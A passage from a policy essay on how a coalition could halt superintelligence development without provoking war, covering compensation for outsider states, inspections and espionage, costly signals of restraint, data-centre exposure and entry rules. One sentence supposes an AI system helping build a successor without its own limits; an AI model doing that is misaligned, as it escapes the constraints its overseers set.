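| 4 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
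| 6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 7 onwards | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Five equal steps would be too few, because the first payment would have to be 1.04, more than the whole prize. The payments are so large because permanently losing one percentage point a year, starting next year, is as bad for the outsider as losing nine points today. If the outsider's chance of winning fell by only one point a year for thirty years, the first payment could be 0.59. Moving slowly therefore requires large payments unless the coalition can wait for decades, which few people who fear superintelligence would want to do.

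The outsider can still fight in each year that a payment is due, so the coalition has a reason to pay. Compensation should therefore arrive each time before the coalition tightens the rules. If the coalition cut off chips first and promised benefits later, the outsider would not trust it to deliver them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests attracting members by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Forethought advises middle powers to also ask for the same commercial terms as American companies, comparable access for their armed forces, and data centres on their own soil. Location matters because a foreign supplier can cut off a cloud service overnight but cannot easily take back chips already in the country. However, having chips in the country would also make a breakout quicker.

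Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. This condition suits the coalition, but an outsider that remembers the 1941 oil embargo on Japan will prefer benefits that nobody can withdraw.

Security guarantees are easier to give but less reliable. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014. A seat on the regime's council might last longer, especially if it let the outside state block further embargoes and so control how fast it declines. The founders would probably refuse to give that state a veto over the limits on training.

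### What inspectors learn

Inspections can stop a coalition from attacking an innocent country on suspicion. If outsiders may inspect the coalition in return, they can check that its members are not secretly building what the coalition has banned. The difficulty is that inspectors also see things unrelated to the ban.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this trade-off for a state that might arm and a rival that might monitor it. Inspections must make cheating too risky without revealing so much that the rival would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If inspections revealed only cheating, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was and even if inspectors sometimes missed it.

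A hypothetical example shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a state would gain 4 from cheating undetected and lose 6 if caught, so it cheats unless the chance of detection is above 40 percent. Its rival prefers peace to an attack by a margin of 3, but every ten percentage points of detection give the rival military knowledge worth 0.5. Inspections are then safe for the inspected state up to a detection rate of 60 percent, so any rate between 40 and 60 percent will work. If the same inspections revealed twice as much, they would be safe only up to 30 percent, which is too low to deter cheating, and no deal would be possible.

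Debs and Monteiro traced preventive war to programmes that rivals cannot see. Coe and Vaynman point out that any government could let inspectors in, but that governments refuse because they can't trust inspectors not to exploit what they find. Much of the secrecy therefore results from a commitment problem.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreements covered only large warships, which spies could count without permission. Coe and Vaynman also argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The interwar and Iraqi arms races, together with the Cold War, account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over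 the past two centuries, so the problem is common.

Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think it is nearly impossible to monitor AI without exposing military secrets. Inspectors in a nuclear power station learn little about the country's army, but AI is used throughout both the economy and the armed forces. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, says that someone monitoring a data centre might learn how fast a country can bring computing power into use, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. Analysts might even work out a laboratory's schedule by combining a narrow series of reports with satellite images and hiring records. A government must also consider what future AI systems could extract from the stored data. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes a similar point about small satellites and AI, which can help verify an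 agreement but also make espionage more effective.

Verifying a halt to superintelligence requires less information than Vaynman and Volpe assume, because inspectors mainly need to know whether a site is training a large new model. Intelligence services can probably find most large data centres anyway, so inspections would add little to an attacker's list of targets. Chips could also produce a cryptographic record of how much computing they had done, without disclosing the model or its training data. Daley wants the inspected country to be able to check what such a system collects, keeps and passes on, but considers this unproven against a hostile government.

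MIRI's agreement would start with inspectors who have constant physical access to the chips, and would rely more on tamper-resistant devices as engineers developed them. These devices would reassure outsiders most, but they would arrive only after the period when outsiders have most reason to fear the regime.

Even with good instruments, governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven, but neither number came from seismologists. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors. Daley thinks opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify it. Meeting their demands would require more intrusive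 checks, which would revive the fear of spying.

### Proving restraint

Other remedies address the belief that the coalition will exploit its advantage. Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could prove that it would not threaten its rivals' survival, even if AI made that easy. They call the two obstacles described earlier the power-shift problem (AI could make today's penalties look trivial) and the type-shift problem (a restrained government may turn aggressive).

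One approach is a costly signal, a step that a government with bad intentions would supposedly not take, but most such signals fail here. Suppose the United States would lose 5 units in a war, and an aggressive American government would gain 20 from dominating its rivals. A restrained government would pay up to 5 for a gesture that prevented the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 25, since it would avoid the war and gain the 20 later. An aggressive government would therefore pay any price that a restrained one would, so the spending does not prove restraint. Costs that continue for years have the same weakness if the government must pay them however it behaves.

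A penalty for breaking the government's promise can work if it is at least as large as the gain from breaking it, which is 20 in the example. Damage to a country's reputation would rarely be that large, so Patell and Guest consider placing assets in escrow. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. It would lose them if it attacked a rival. It might be able to retake the chips by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked the rival.

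The other approach is a foreclosure guarantee, which would make aggression very difficult or impossible. Developers could, for example, build AI systems that lack dangerous military abilities or refuse to use them against other countries. But nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and a rival would have to check the systems it knew about and confirm that there were no secret ones. A harmless system might also invent something that people could turn into a weapon, or help to build a successor without the same limits.

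Even a strong signal of restraint may not prevent an attack, because a government's intentions can change. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that would lose *c* in a preventive war and *V* if it were dominated waits only if it thinks the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no more than *c*/*V*. If *c* is 2 and *V* is 10, the limit is 20 percent. Suppose each presidential election has a 5 percent chance of producing an aggressive government. The chance that at least one does is 18.5 percent over four elections and 22.6 percent over five. The rival would therefore wait if it expected American dominance within four elections, but attack now if it expected dominance only after five.

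Some suggested measures would need no new technology. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. It could also report more secret weapons programmes to Congress, or require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Such a law might not cover a fast attack by machines if it were worded like a 2014 bill, which defined a significant armed conflict as one in which American forces fight for more than a week.

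Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to prove to a rival that is certain that the United States will gain, and wants to use, a decisive advantage, though several overlapping policies and some technical breakthroughs might make it possible. A rival with realistic doubts about this needs much less reassurance, and one that expects the advantage to be temporary needs reassurance only for a while. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept the escrow scheme or the other drastic measures today, and they are not sure that it should.

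A coalition that also halts its own work would gain less from abusing the regime, so it could use the same devices with smaller penalties. If abuse were worth 2 instead of 20, the penalty would only have to be 2. The MIRI agreement currently makes little use of these devices, since it lets a single member attack before the council has voted. Requiring a vote first, except when a superintelligence might be days away, would be a simple way to reassure outsiders.

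### Protecting data centres or leaving them exposed

A state has less reason to attack if it expects the attack to fail. Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, which puts resilience ahead of winning the AI race and is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep as many options open as it can.

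In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller writes that a country can protect itself by intercepting attacks, hiding or strengthening its facilities, or keeping spares, including in allied countries. These measures threaten rivals much less than missiles do. But the country must pay for most of them in advance, and an attacker can choose whatever it has left unprotected. Protection is also a poor deterrent against very cheap attacks, such as some cyberattacks, because the attacker loses little by trying. Companies may resist the expense. Mueller is more enthusiastic about better ways to identify who carried out a covert attack, which have no obvious drawback.

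Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, monitor each other's work closely, and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. They would also protect their infrastructure and societies well enough to survive an attack and respond. He accepts that the promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. He intends the plan for a world in which both keep developing AI, and he expects progress to be gradual. If progress is sudden, the promise not to attack would be most needed at the point when it was also hardest to keep.

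Under a control regime, the same concrete and spare power lines could also protect a country that is breaking the rules. If a coalition relies on enforcement strikes, every improvement in a data centre's defences makes cheating safer. A member that feared it could not stop a violator later might then attack before the defences were finished.

Supporters of MAIM draw the opposite conclusion and want governments to leave data centres exposed, which would in effect give rivals a hostage. Forethought proposes something similar for middle powers that supply chips to the United States. They could demand kill switches on American data centres and use them if Washington cut off their access to AI. Forethought also mentions putting the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

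Mueller warns that exposure reassures rivals only if they believe they could do enough damage to deter a betrayal. Nuclear powers are vulnerable because physics makes missile defence difficult, not because they chose to be. The American AI industry would be hard to leave exposed because it is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies. Exposed computing hardware may also give rivals little reassurance, since the quantitative model described earlier suggests that attacking it late gains little time. Exposure also makes attacks by terrorists and hasty governments more likely.

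Mueller points out that no country can maximise both protection and exposure. A coalition could, however, leave its largest training sites exposed to attack and defend its chip factories, power grids, inspection satellites and nuclear command systems. An outsider would then gain little by attacking the regime's equipment, but could still strike back if the members restarted their own race. This division would work less well if many small sites could together train a dangerous model.

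### Who joins first

The entry rules decide which states are outsiders on the first day, and how powerful they are.

| Entry rule | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the strongest outsiders | No great power has to fight the regime from outside | One refusal delays everything |
| Start with a few leading states | The states with the most dangerous projects stop first | The others face rules they did not write |
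| Start once membership reaches a threshold | Early members do not face a superpower alone | Everyone can see the deadline coming |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows the risk of making a treaty wait for particular countries to ratify it. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have done so, and after thirty years it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States, China and India, have not ratified it. Most countries have stopped testing anyway, but a laboratory close to superintelligence might not stop its work while a treaty awaited ratification.

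The NPT took effect in 1970 without two nuclear powers, France and China, which did not join until 1992. Neither used force to oppose it, perhaps because it did not limit their arsenals. A halt to AI would require more of a country in their position.

MIRI expects the agreement's two founding members, the United States and China, to have enough influence to bring in nearly all other states. The halt would not last without the rest of the world. MIRI estimated in November 2025 that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before the next developer caught up. The American pause would probably gain even less today, since Raschka calculates that the best Kimi model is only about three months behind.

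Vaynman and Volpe also favour a small group, which they call an "AI cartel". Its member states and companies would agree on hardware, watermarks or safety rules that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. Because the group would not try to stop AI development, it would frighten outsiders less than an embargo would, but it also would not stop superintelligence.

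A threshold, such as the 20 percent of world output and population in the middle-power proposal, protects early members from retaliation, but it also lets a hostile superpower identify which country to press. If membership stood at 19 percent, the next country to sign would bring all the penalties into force, so the superpower would concentrate its threats and bribes on that country. The drafters could reduce this pressure by phasing in the penalties after the threshold is reached, though outsiders would then have more time to prepare.

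### The price of delay

Waiting for reluctant states and phasing in controls both let dangerous work continue for longer. Suppose unrestricted AI development carries a 2 percent risk of extinction each year, and the regime reduces this in equal yearly steps, from 2 percent in the first year to one third of a percent in the sixth. The total risk over the six years is about 7 percent. If a nuclear war would be half as bad as extinction, the slow approach is worth it only if imposing everything at once would raise the risk of such a war by more than about 14 percentage points. If the yearly risk from unrestricted development is 0.2 percent, the threshold is about 1.4 points.

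The people who most fear superintelligence have the most reason to impose controls quickly, but doing so is also the most likely way to give a state outside the regime a deadline for attacking. MIRI warns that delay could make a halt harder to verify, because chips may spread or AI may start to speed up its own development. It also concedes that a halt would give up useful AI and impose costs on industry, so acting in haste would mean large losses for little benefit if the danger turned out to be small.

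A coalition could ease the conflict by introducing some rules sooner than others. Its members could cap their own training immediately, which would take nothing from outsiders and would end the race they had most reason to fear. The coalition could then phase in the chip embargo, with compensation, while it negotiated with the states that had not joined. If those states needed a couple of years to catch up, as MIRI estimates, the coalition would have about that long to complete these steps.

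Two years may not be enough to shift the balance of power much. In the model, even if the coalition gave the outsider the entire prize in both years, it could lower the outsider's chance of winning a war only from 0.6 to about 0.48 without provoking one. To lower it further in that time, the coalition would have to either persuade the outsider to join or risk a war.
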